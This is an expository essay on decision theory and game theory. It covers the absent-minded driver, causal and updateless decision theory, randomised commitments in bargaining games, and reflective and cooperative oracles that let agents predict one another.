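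A real agent may or may not have access to such strings. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Garrabrant distinguishes a deterministic UDT agent from a randomised one, which he describes as a deterministic agent that can toss a fair coin as often as it likes without penalty. He first doubted that the driver could randomise, because a deterministic agent does the same thing whenever it is in the same situation. He then conceded that the two junctions can differ in details, as long as those details don't tell the driver which one he is at. For example, the driver could exit whenever the seconds on his watch read less than 20. This rule is deterministic, but he would exit about a third of the time, more or less independently at each junction. A pseudorandom number calculated from his memories would not work if his memories were the same at both.

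### Second thoughts on the road

Continuing with probability 2/3 is the best plan from the bar, but Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver may want to abandon it on the road. At a junction he needs a belief about which one he has reached. He always reaches the first and reaches the second on two trips in three, so over many trips 3/5 of his visits are to the first junction. Suppose he uses 3/5 as his probability of being there, and considers choosing a new p for the rest of the trip. The value of doing so is

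3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This peaks at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, whereas keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6, so changing the plan looks like an improvement. But a driver who reasons this way will change his plan at the first junction on every trip, and continuing with probability 1/3 throughout averages only 1. The only policy he would never want to revise in this way is continuing with probability 4/9. It averages about 1.19, less than he would get by tossing a fair coin.

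Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. This is how a CDT agent reasons. If he is sure that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, his options are worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

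The acts tie, so the plan made in the bar is ratifiable. But the tie gives the driver no reason to follow the plan, as with Harper's mixture in Damascus. A CDT agent that always broke ties in favour of exiting would average 0.

The test also fails to give an answer if the driver has no coin. If he is sure that he always continues, exiting looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1. If he is sure that he always exits, he must be at the first junction, and continuing looks better, with an expected payoff of 4 against 0. Yet always continuing is the better of the two plans. Wei Dai asks why the driver should not just recompute the plan at each junction and carry it out, which is what a UDT agent does.

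Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded by Aumann and his co-authors either. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind at one junction should not take that as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They think he should obviously commit to the best plan if he can, but doubt that decision theory has a definite answer to how he should reason once he is under way.

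The probability of 3/5 is also open to dispute. The driver could instead give each trip its original probability and divide it equally among the junctions on that trip, which makes the probability of being at the first junction 2/3. A CDT agent with this belief values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so it won't ratify the best plan. It settles on continuing with probability about 0.74, which slightly lowers its expected payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein show that such beliefs can lead to larger losses in other problems. In one example, a fair coin decides whether a traveller makes one stop or two stops that feel identical. At every stop, a traveller who divides probabilities this way thinks there is an even chance that this is the one-stop trip, and so accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if it is and loses $1 if it is not. On two-stop trips the traveller loses the bet twice, so the bets lose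 an average of 45 cents a trip.

The driver who uses 3/5 must instead explain why he valued the trip at 4/3 in the bar but values it at 8/5 at a junction, although he always knew that he would reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, observe that an absent-minded person's probabilities can change without any new information. Here, the probability that the trip ends at the disastrous exit falls from 1/3 in the bar to 1/5 at a junction. Pengvado, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, explained why the driver should not maximise the higher figure. It is an average over visits to junctions, so it counts a trip twice if the trip passes through both junctions, even though each trip pays only once. Maximising it would lead him to continue with probability 0.53.

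### When CDT can agree with the best policy

The tie at p = 2/3 arises because 2/3 is the best p. If the driver raises p slightly, each junction changes his average payoff in proportion to the advantage of continuing over exiting there, weighted by how often he reaches it. At the best p, these weighted advantages add up to zero. The belief of 3/5 weights the junctions in the same proportion, so a CDT agent that holds it expects the same payoff from either act. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in any one-player problem with imperfect memory, an agent whose beliefs are weighted this way has no reason to deviate from the best behaviour strategy.

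Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the result to agents with predictors and twins. They start from an old idea about Newcomb's problem, that if the predictor simulates the agent, the agent cannot be sure that it is not the simulation. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation and cares about the real agent's winnings. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. A CDT agent therefore values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both.

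Most predictors and twins don't run exact copies of the agent, but they may still respond to its policy. Cooper and colleagues have the agent assign some probability to being each thing that responds. Roughly, the probability is higher for things that act more often or respond more strongly to a small change in the agent's policy. If the responses are differentiable, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable for a CDT agent with these beliefs.

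Policies that are not best can be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who decides twice with her memory wiped in between and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

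F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea's average payoff is then 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Three policies are ratifiable:

| Probability of cooperating | Dorothea's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy available to her. It is ratifiable because the payoff curve is flat at its lowest point as well as at its highest, so a small change in either direction seems to make no difference. A CDT agent that has settled on 0.36 therefore has no reason to change it, whereas a UDT agent compares the payoffs of the policies and chooses 0.88.

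The response to the agent's policy can contain jumps. Nozick's predictor, for example, fills the opaque box only at p = 1. Cooper and colleagues also prove that for some problems with such jumps, the best policy is not ratifiable for CDT under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions: the agent must give some probability to being an exact copy of itself if there is one, and no probability to being in a situation that never arises.

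A UDT agent avoids these difficulties because it never needs a probability for where it is. In cousin_it's model, it needs only the probabilities of chance events and the final payoffs. One contributor to the discussion of Wei Dai's post found this unsatisfying, because the driver surely has some degree of belief about which junction he is at, and UDT gives the right policy without specifying what that belief should be.

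### Copies that must act differently

Isbell pictured the forgetful player differently, as an organisation whose members share the same interests but have to follow the same instructions because it cannot communicate with them separately. On this reading, the driver's two junctions could stand for two people who never meet, and the driver's problem is close to the one Garrabrant set for two identical copies, who win only if one says A and the other says B.

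A randomised UDT agent can win this game half the time, but only if each copy has a private coin. A deterministic one always loses, because its chosen function from observations to answers gives both copies the same answer.

Now suppose one copy finds the number 1 on the wall of its room and the other finds the number 2. A policy can then give a different answer for each number, so the copies should be able to win every time without a coin. Whether they do depends on the version of UDT. Abram Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, describes the original version, UDT 1.0, as choosing one act at a time. On seeing the number 1, the agent uses its prior beliefs to estimate how well things would go if its code returned A for that number, and if it returned B. Both estimates depend on what the code returns for the number 2. If the agent's prior is evenly split about that,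 A and B tie. The copy that sees the number 2 is in the same position, so if both copies break ties alphabetically, both say A and lose.

UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing a complete mapping from observations to acts before looking up the act for the present observation:

| Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Lose |
| A | B | Win |
| B | A | Win |
| B | B | Lose |

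Two of the mappings win, so there is still a tie. But both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same mapping and give different answers.

A label would also help the driver. Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating him as two agents who are equally likely to be the one at the first junction, and who each take the other's behaviour as given. In one equilibrium of this game, both agents follow the driver's usual policy. In another, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues is at the first junction and the driver gets home, so the average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver cannot achieve this, because he cannot know which of the two agents he is. If he did know, UDT 1.1 would assign "exit" to one agent and "continue" to the other, and he would not need to randomise.

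### Accepting unfair offers at random

The copies want the same thing, so a policy that is best for one is best for both. A randomised policy can also be useful when the other agent has its own goals, because it changes what that agent finds worth doing.

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder k dollars out of 10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder that decides only when the offer arrives will take any positive amount. A proposer that knows this will offer $1.

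The responder can prevent this with a policy of refusing anything below an even split. A proposer who knows the policy will offer $5. But if an offer of $4 arrives anyway, perhaps because the proposer honestly thinks it is fair, the $10 is lost for certain. Randomising gives the same incentive at a lower price. The responder accepts an offer of k with a probability q low enough that q(10 − k), the proposer's average payoff, is just below 5. For an offer of $4, q must be just under 5/6. The table gives the limits that the responder stays slightly below when the offer is unfair:

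| Offer | Probability of accepting | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $4 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

At exactly these probabilities, the proposer would be indifferent between a fair offer and an unfair one. Slightly lower probabilities make the fair offer better, so the policy deters unfair offers from a proposer who knows it and wants as much money as possible. The responder still accepts even the worst offers more than half the time.

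The responder must be willing to follow the policy even after the coin comes up "refuse", when accepting would still get it $4. A CDT agent would accept, and a proposer who foresaw this would not be deterred. A UDT agent refuses, because refusing one time in six is part of the policy it judged best before it saw the offer.

The coin must also be private. Suppose a single random number determines which offers the responder will accept, and the proposer can foresee that number. The proposer then makes the lowest offer the responder will accept. With the probabilities in the table and offers in whole dollars, the proposer averages about $7.73 and the responder about $2.27.

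Against a proposer who will offer $4 whatever the responder does, the randomised policy costs the responder an average of 67 cents compared with always accepting. If a fraction s of proposers always offer $4 and the rest respond to the policy, always accepting averages 4s + (1 − s) dollars, and randomising averages about 3.33s + 5(1 − s). Randomising is therefore better unless more than six in seven proposers always offer $4.

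The same method applies to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both go straight, they crash and get −100 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve they get 0. They could agree to let a shared coin decide who swerves, for an average of 2 each. Suppose one driver instead announces that it will never swerve. If the other responds by swerving 97% of the time, the threatening driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the agreement would have given it.

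If the threat comes anyway, the driver who receives it averages −3.97, which is far better than the −100 from never giving way but worse than the −1 from always giving way. Choosing the right probability also requires knowing how much the other driver stands to gain. If going straight past a swerving opponent were worth 50 to the threatening driver rather than 5, a 3% risk of a crash would leave it with an average of 45.5, and the threat would be well worth making.

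### Several updateless agents

Nothing in UDT singles out $5 as the amount to insist on. Against a proposer who makes the best response to the responder's policy, the best policy is to refuse anything below $9. The proposer then offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. Demski notes that a UDT agent has a similar advantage in Chicken over an opponent who observes its policy and responds to it, because the agent can commit to going straight and the opponent then has to swerve.

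Two UDT agents cannot both have this advantage. If the responder commits to refusing anything below $9 while the proposer commits to offering no more than $1, both get nothing. Demski argues that each agent tries to settle its policy first so that the other must respond to it, but would also like to understand how the other will respond before committing. The result, he writes, is "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy that covers every possible reaction is harder to work out than a single act, and the race leaves less time for it. A later version, UDT 2, lets the agent decide how long to think before it chooses a policy, but the agent must make that decision using early beliefs, which may be poor.

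Randomised acceptance limits the damage when the agents disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer thinks an even split is fair and the responder thinks it deserves $6. The responder accepts an offer of $5 with a probability of just under 4/5, so each averages just under $4 instead of $5. If the responder thinks it deserves $7, each gets about $3. These losses are smaller than those from outright refusal, but the policy does not reconcile the two ideas of fairness. It also gives the responder a reason to adopt a more demanding idea of fairness if it expects the proposer to give way.

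Private coins cannot replace an agreement. If two identical drivers in Chicken use the same randomised policy with private coins, the best they can do is go straight with probability 1/52, which is worth about 0.04 to each. The shared coin is worth 2, but they have to agree to use it and on what each result means. UDT 1.1 solves this for copies because they have the same prior and the same goals, so they arrive at the same mapping. Demski sees no good reason to expect separate agents to share a prior. They could each adopt the policy they would favour from behind a veil of ignorance, but each would have to construct the veil from its own beliefs, so the veils might not match.

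He thinks agents normally come to expect the same equilibrium by learning, either from real encounters or by imagining repeated ones. A UDT agent that fixes its policy in advance gives up much of this information. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result either. By the folk theorem, rational players in a repeated game can settle into any of a very large number of equilibria, some very bad for everyone. If each agent can make its policy conditional on the other's, they have more options, but they still have to arrive at the same equilibrium.

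One commenter on Demski's post argued that a UDT agent could at least think for longer without becoming easier to exploit, and offered a program that plays Chicken by searching for proofs about its opponent. The program swerves unless it can prove that the opponent will swerve. The commenter thought it could resist an opponent who became reckless to exploit it, because it would crash and the opponent would gain nothing from being reckless. Another commenter replied that a human who knew how the program worked would go straight, and that the program, with its much greater computing power, would predict this and swerve.

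Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary empirical uncertainty, such as how a coin has landed. He suggests that an agent might have to learn when to behave as if it were updateless about what other reasoners will conclude, but he leaves open whether that would help several such agents coordinate.

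## Oracles that answer at random so that agents can predict each other

An agent that wants to respond to another agent's policy must first work out what that policy is. If both agents do this, each has to predict a reasoner that is predicting it, which is impossible even with unlimited computing power. It becomes possible if the agents can consult an oracle that answers some questions at random, and the questions determine how random its answers have to be.

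### The diagonal problem

Suppose a predictor is a deterministic program that reads the source code of any other program and returns 0 or 1 as a forecast of that program's output. A programmer can then write a contrary program that gives its own code to the predictor and outputs the opposite of the forecast. So no deterministic predictor can be right about every program, a proof that logicians call a diagonal argument.

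A predictor cannot solve this problem by simulating the contrary program, because the contrary program runs the predictor, which simulates the contrary program again, and so on without end.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe the same difficulty between two deterministic players of Matching Pennies who, like Gibbard's robots, can read each other's code. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who argued that a machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly and also take part in the game. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish. It would let the players predict ordinary programs but not, in general, each other, because both players would have the oracle.

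Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose probabilities, but the theorist then has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, even though real players are physical objects like any other. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a model in which an agent could treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its surroundings.

### What a reflective oracle does

Their solution is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. A query consists of a program M and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult the oracle, but it must finish with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it uses this oracle. The oracle is reflective if it obeys the following rules for every query:

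- If P(M = 1) > p, it returns 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, it returns 0 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) = p, it may return 1 with any probability.

If the oracle returns 1, this means that M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The exception is when the probability is exactly p, where the oracle may return either 1 or 0.

Each answer is a fresh, independent draw, even if two programs submit the same query, so the oracle works like a private coin whose odds other programs can look up. A program can estimate another's odds to any precision by trying successive thresholds and halving the range each time. It cannot determine the exact value, however, and this blocks the diagonal argument. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, this limit arises because the answer may be random when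 the threshold equals the probability.

### How random the answer must be

Let the contrary program M query the oracle about itself with the threshold 1/2. M outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1, and 1 if the oracle returns 0. Let r be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then P(M = 1) = 1 − r.

- If r is below 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then return 1 with certainty, so r would have to be 1.
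- If r is above 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then return 0 with certainty, so r would have to be 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then return 1 with any probability, including 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by flipping a fair coin. An almost deterministic answer would fail too, just like a deterministic one. If the oracle returned 1 with 99% probability, M would output 1 with 1% probability, so the correct answer would always be 0.

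Relaxing the rules slightly does not help much. If the oracle had to be right only when P(M = 1) differs from the threshold by more than one percentage point, it would still have to return 1 between 49% and 51% of the time.

How random the oracle must be depends on the program. If M queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 0.99 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the only consistent oracle returns 1 1% of the time, and M outputs 1 99% of the time. The oracle's answer is nearly deterministic in this case, but a 2% chance of returning 1 would be wrong.

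In Newcomb's problem, the contrary chooser who hears the predicted probability must flip a coin to make a prediction of 1/2 come true. The contrary program instead gets all of its randomness from the oracle's answers.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The contrary program is only one of infinitely many programs, and their queries can refer to one another in complicated ways. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy them all.

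A table can list the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. An arbitrary table will contain inconsistencies, but it can be revised. For a query (M, p), the revised entry is 1 if the table gives M a probability above p, 0 if below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if exactly p. For a program, the revised entry comes from looking one step ahead. If the program is about to toss a coin or consult the oracle, the revised entry is the average of the probabilities listed for its two possible continuations, weighted by the chance of each. A table that is one of its own possible revisions describes a reflective oracle.

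Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also the usual way to prove that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees such a table under certain conditions. Every table must have at least one revision, and any average of two revisions of a table must also be a revision of it. If a sequence of tables converges, and a matching sequence of their revisions does too, the limit of the revisions must be a revision of the limiting table. This last condition holds because, if M's probability in the limit is above p, it is above p in all the tables from some point on, so their revised answers are all 1. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem because the table has infinitely many entries.

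Random answers are necessary for the condition about averages. If the oracle could return only a definite 0 or 1 at a tie, the average of those two revisions would not be a revision. The contrary program's revised value drops from 1 to 0 as r increases past 1/2. It can equal r only at 1/2, and only because random answers there allow every value between 0 and 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the stronger result that one can fix the oracle's answers to any set of queries in advance and still find rule-obeying answers to all the others. The same proof works for a modified set of rules that covers programs that might run forever.

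The proof doesn't show how to build an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues report that a computer can calculate better and better approximations of one, but that there is no way to tell how close any of them is. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a fully computable version, which covers only programs with short running times.

### A CDT agent that consults the oracle

An agent in a world full of similar agents can find its best act with a single query to a reflective oracle. It couldn't do this by simulating the world, because the simulated agents would run simulations too.

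In the model, a world program simulates the agent's surroundings, including any other agents. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, the program first draws one of the agent's hypotheses at random. Each act also has a modified world program, which replaces the agent's output with that act and runs everything else as before. The other agents' choices therefore don't change with the act, which is how the construction implements causal decision theory (CDT).

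Suppose the agent has two acts, 0 and 1, and that its utilities lie between 0 and 1. A comparison program E runs both modified worlds, notes the resulting utilities u(0) and u(1), and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1, averaged over all chance events in the two worlds, is above 1/2 if act 1 has the higher expected utility and below 1/2 if act 0 does. The agent queries the oracle about E with the threshold 1/2 and performs the act the oracle returns.

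In one of the paper's examples, act 0 earns the agent $20 and act 1 earns it $15. If utility is the number of dollars divided by 25, E outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4. An agent that ran E and copied its output would choose the better act only 60% of the time. The oracle returns 0 every time because E is more likely to output 0 than 1, and it would do the same if act 0 earned only one cent more than act 1. The agent is therefore deterministic unless its two acts are exactly tied.

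An agent with more than two acts can compare act 0 with act 1, then the winner with act 2, and so on. This still avoids the regress, because each agent only consults the oracle and acts on its answers, so a world program with many such agents still finishes.

### Several agents and Nash equilibrium

A world program can contain several of these agents, with a comparison program for each. If one of an agent's acts is better given the probabilities of the other agents' acts, the oracle must return that act, so the agent can randomise only when its acts tie. The same condition defines a Nash equilibrium, which lets Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play an equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries.

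Matching Pennies has two players, the matcher and the mismatcher. Act 1 is heads, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The matcher shows heads with probability x, and the mismatcher shows heads with probability y.

The matcher expects y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. The mismatcher expects 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would make the matcher always show heads, which would make the mismatcher always show tails, and y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, the matcher would always show tails, the mismatcher would always show heads, and y would be 1. So y must be 1/2, and so must x, since any other value of x would make y 0 or 1. Together the two players behave like the contrary program, and if either showed one side even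 51% of the time, the other's response would be completely predictable.

The odds need not be even, although both queries use the threshold 1/2. Suppose the matcher's utility is 1 for matching on heads but 1/2 for matching on tails. The matcher's acts then have equal expected utility when y = (1 − y)/2, so the oracle must have the mismatcher show heads with probability 1/3. The mismatcher's payoffs have not changed and it is still indifferent between its acts, but its odds have changed because the matcher would otherwise become predictable.

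Like Harper's man in Damascus, an indifferent agent in this model has no positive reason to randomise. It still randomises at the right odds, because an oracle that returned answers at any other odds would not be reflective. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to ratifiability, but their rule applies to the probabilities of all the agents at once, while a ratifiability rule applies to one agent's reasons for acting.

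In this model, each player is a program inside a larger program, and an agent can calculate its best act without being told which other parts of the world are agents. Binmore's objection doesn't apply, because an agent can know its opponents' odds exactly enough to respond to them while still playing the game. But the model assumes that every agent has access to the same oracle, and that its beliefs about the world include the programs it is playing against. Wyeth and colleagues study agents that have to learn which programs those are.

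Nash equilibria can also be used to construct oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of queries whose programs consult the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times. They convert these queries into a game whose equilibria give correct answers, so any method of finding equilibria will also find the answers.

For the contrary program, the game has three players. The main player's probability of playing 1 stands for r, the oracle's probability of returning 1. Playing 0 earns it 1/2, while playing 1 earns it the probability that the contrary program outputs 1. If the program took the main player's move as the oracle's answer, playing 1 would earn nothing, so the main player would always play 0. The program would then always output 1, and the oracle's answer would be wrong. The program therefore uses the move of a second player, the copy. A third player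 plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy, with payoffs that force the copy to play 1 with the same probability as the main player. In equilibrium, all the relevant probabilities are 1/2.

### The choice among equilibria

Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives the same result. Osborne's concert game has three equilibria, in which the two people both go to the first concert, both go to the second, or each go to their favourite with probability 2/3.

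All three outcomes are consistent with the agents' programs. Fallenstein and colleagues can set the oracle's answers to the agents' queries to the odds for any one equilibrium, and their stronger existence theorem lets them fill in the rest of the oracle to fit those answers. The same two programs both go to the first concert under one oracle and to the second under another. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point". The agents' beliefs match because they consult the same oracle, but the model does not explain how separate agents would come to share one. This leaves the difficulty Demski found, that several UDT agents may have no common starting point.

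The oracle doesn't provide a shared coin either. Its answers are independent, so the concert-goers can't use them to alternate between the two concerts, as they could with a public coin toss.

The choice of oracle cannot always vary continuously with the program. Suppose a program outputs 1 outright with probability t. With a further probability of 1/4, it queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, and copies the answer. Otherwise, it outputs 0. The oracle must return 0 when t is below 1/4 and 1 when t is above 1/2. In between, it can consistently return 0 every time, 1 every time, or 1 with probability 2 − 4t. Under any rule for picking an oracle for each t, the probability of returning 1 has to jump somewhere as t increases.

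*A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* notes that jumps like this make decision problems harder to analyse, because a small change in an agent's policy can produce a quite different oracle. The jumps happen because a mixture of two reflective oracles need not be reflective, just as a mixture of two Nash equilibria need not be an equilibrium. A mixture of correlated equilibria is always a correlated equilibrium, so the post uses correlated equilibria to develop a substitute for reflective oracles.

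### Two agents that still defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the oracle can give only one answer. With Osborne's payoffs, a player always earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. If we divide the payoffs by 3 to fit them between 0 and 1, and let act 1 be cooperation, the comparison program outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, whatever the other player does. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent defects.

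The result is the same if the two agents are twins. The modified world program replaces one agent's output but leaves the twin's query unchanged, so neither agent treats the other's choice as depending on its own.

The twins can do better if each runs a program that cooperates with exactly the same probability as the other player. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then queries the oracle with one threshold after another until it is clear whether the other player's probability of cooperating is above that number. If it is, the program cooperates.

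When two of these programs meet, they can both cooperate with any probability x, as long as it is the same for both. Each then gets an average payoff of 1 + x, so the outcomes range from mutual defection (x = 0) to mutual cooperation (x = 1), and the oracle determines x. But if one program instead cooperates one percentage point less often than the other (or never, if the other's probability is below one percent), the only consistent outcome is mutual defection.

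### Cooperative oracles

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* (2017) presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon on a way to select the better outcome. Each program has a utility function, and the method chooses a reflective oracle whose outcome is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. When two matching programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative oracle is the one under which both cooperate for certain. The oracle must still give correct answers about programs that follow their own code, so it cannot make two CDT agents cooperate.

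A companion post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formulates the selection as a bargaining procedure. Each player has a fair set, the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that keeps the outcome in its fair set, and these responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is fair to everyone. One can find a Pareto optimum by keeping the fair outcomes that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on.

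The post applies the procedure to a Prisoner's Dilemma that matches Osborne's apart from a constant. A matching player's fair set contains the outcomes in which it cooperates no more often than the other player. A demanding player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 and the other 1.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 2.1, it insists that the other get at least 0.1 less than 1.8. With Osborne's payoffs, the results are:

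| Player 1 | Player 2 | Outcome | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Matching | Both always cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| Demanding | Demanding | Both cooperate with probability 23/30 | 1.77 and 1.77 |
| Matching | Always cooperates | Player 1 may cooperate with any probability | From 2 and 2 to 3 and 0 |

Players whose demands conflict lose something but avoid a complete breakdown, as with the randomised refusal of unfair offers. Demanding more doesn't help against a matching player either, since both would again cooperate with probability 23/30. The last row shows that Pareto optimality may leave a great deal undecided. The procedure also takes each player's idea of fairness as given, and Garrabrant describes how to choose one as a wide-open question.

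The ideas came from an attempt to improve NicerBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The improved program was meant to cooperate with itself under every reflective oracle and never lose even slightly to an exploiter.

### Spectators and dependence

Pareto optimality stops being useful when the procedure covers all programs. For every program there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change that helps one program hurts another, and every outcome is Pareto optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, adding one powerless spectator who wants both prisoners to do badly makes mutual defection Pareto optimal.

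*Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* deals with spectators by recording which players depend on which others. A change counts as an improvement for a player if that player gains, nobody it depends on loses, and only players who depend on it act differently. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the spectator, so moving to mutual cooperation counts as an improvement for them even though the spectator loses. With finitely many players, there is always an outcome that nobody can improve in this sense. One finds it by choosing a Pareto optimum for a group whose members depend only on each other, holding that group's behaviour fixed, and then moving on to the remaining players.

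With infinitely many players, there may be no such outcome. The post gives an example with an endless chain of players, each wanting a high probability of outputting 1. If the previous player's probability is positive, a player must use half of it. Otherwise, the player may use any probability. In every fair outcome, some player far enough back in the chain has probability 0 and could raise it to 1 without affecting any player it depends on. The post therefore also accepts limits of optimal outcomes. It proves that a solution exists under this weaker standard, but the standard also allows every player in the chain to have probability 0.

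A commenter objected that dependence should not be all or nothing. Suppose the spectator must give an extra 0.0000000001 units of utility to either prisoner and can choose which one. The prisoners now depend on the spectator, so everyone depends on everyone else, and mutual defection counts as optimal again. The post's author agreed and had no solution. The introduction to the series defines dependence by whether a program queries the oracle about another program, a definition it calls clunky.

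### From strategies to oracles

The proofs about fair sets cover only players' probabilities, but an oracle must also answer every query that any program might make. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* reports that the existence proof carries over to oracles. However, its method for building an oracle that produces a particular outcome requires each player's response to vary continuously with what the others do. An exact maximiser in Matching Pennies fails this condition because its response jumps when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. It has to be replaced with a player whose response changes very steeply but continuously around that point.

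One might hope to do without the assumption by treating the oracle's freedom at ties as the player's range of possible responses. The post gives a counterexample. A program queries the oracle about whether a fair coin lands heads more than half the time. If the oracle returns 0, the program makes move 3. If the oracle returns 1, the program submits the same query again, and makes move 1 if the answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The coin is exactly at the threshold, so the oracle may return 1 with any probability r:

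| r | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| about 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

An even mixture of the first two rows would give 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this, because getting move 1 62.5% of the time requires the value of r in the last row. An average of possible responses is therefore not always a possible response, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the set of possible responses.

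Others have tried other ways to narrow the choice of oracle. Participants in a 2015 workshop, described in *MIRIx Stanford report*, looked for a counterpart to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that allows a tiny chance that each player acts at random. *Distributed Cooperation* presents a procedure for reaching a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would produce, for any finite number of players and moves. Garrabrant planned another post on alternative notions of dependence but later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject.

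## Softmax choice and what remains as the noise vanishes

A CDT agent that consults a reflective oracle takes the better of two acts with certainty, even if it is better by only a cent. A softmax agent takes the better act more often than the worse one, by a margin that varies smoothly with the difference in payoff. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, defined an equilibrium between softmax agents and called it thermodynamic, because the softmax rule has the form that physicists use for matter at a given temperature, with lower temperatures meaning less noise.

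Kosoy wanted a standard for ideal agents' play that would rule out some unwanted Nash equilibria in games whose moves are themselves conditional policies. She used the limit of the softmax equilibria as the temperature goes to zero. Even with almost no noise, an agent can fall well short of playing like a perfect maximiser where a choice hardly affects its payoff.

### The softmax rule

Let U(a) be the expected utility of option a, given the probabilities with which the other players act. At temperature T, a softmax agent picks a with probability proportional to exp(U(a)/T). With two options A and B, this gives

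P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/T)).

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility divided by T. The agent picks the better option 73% of the time if the difference equals T, 99% if it is 4.6 times T, and 99.99% if it is 9.2 times T.

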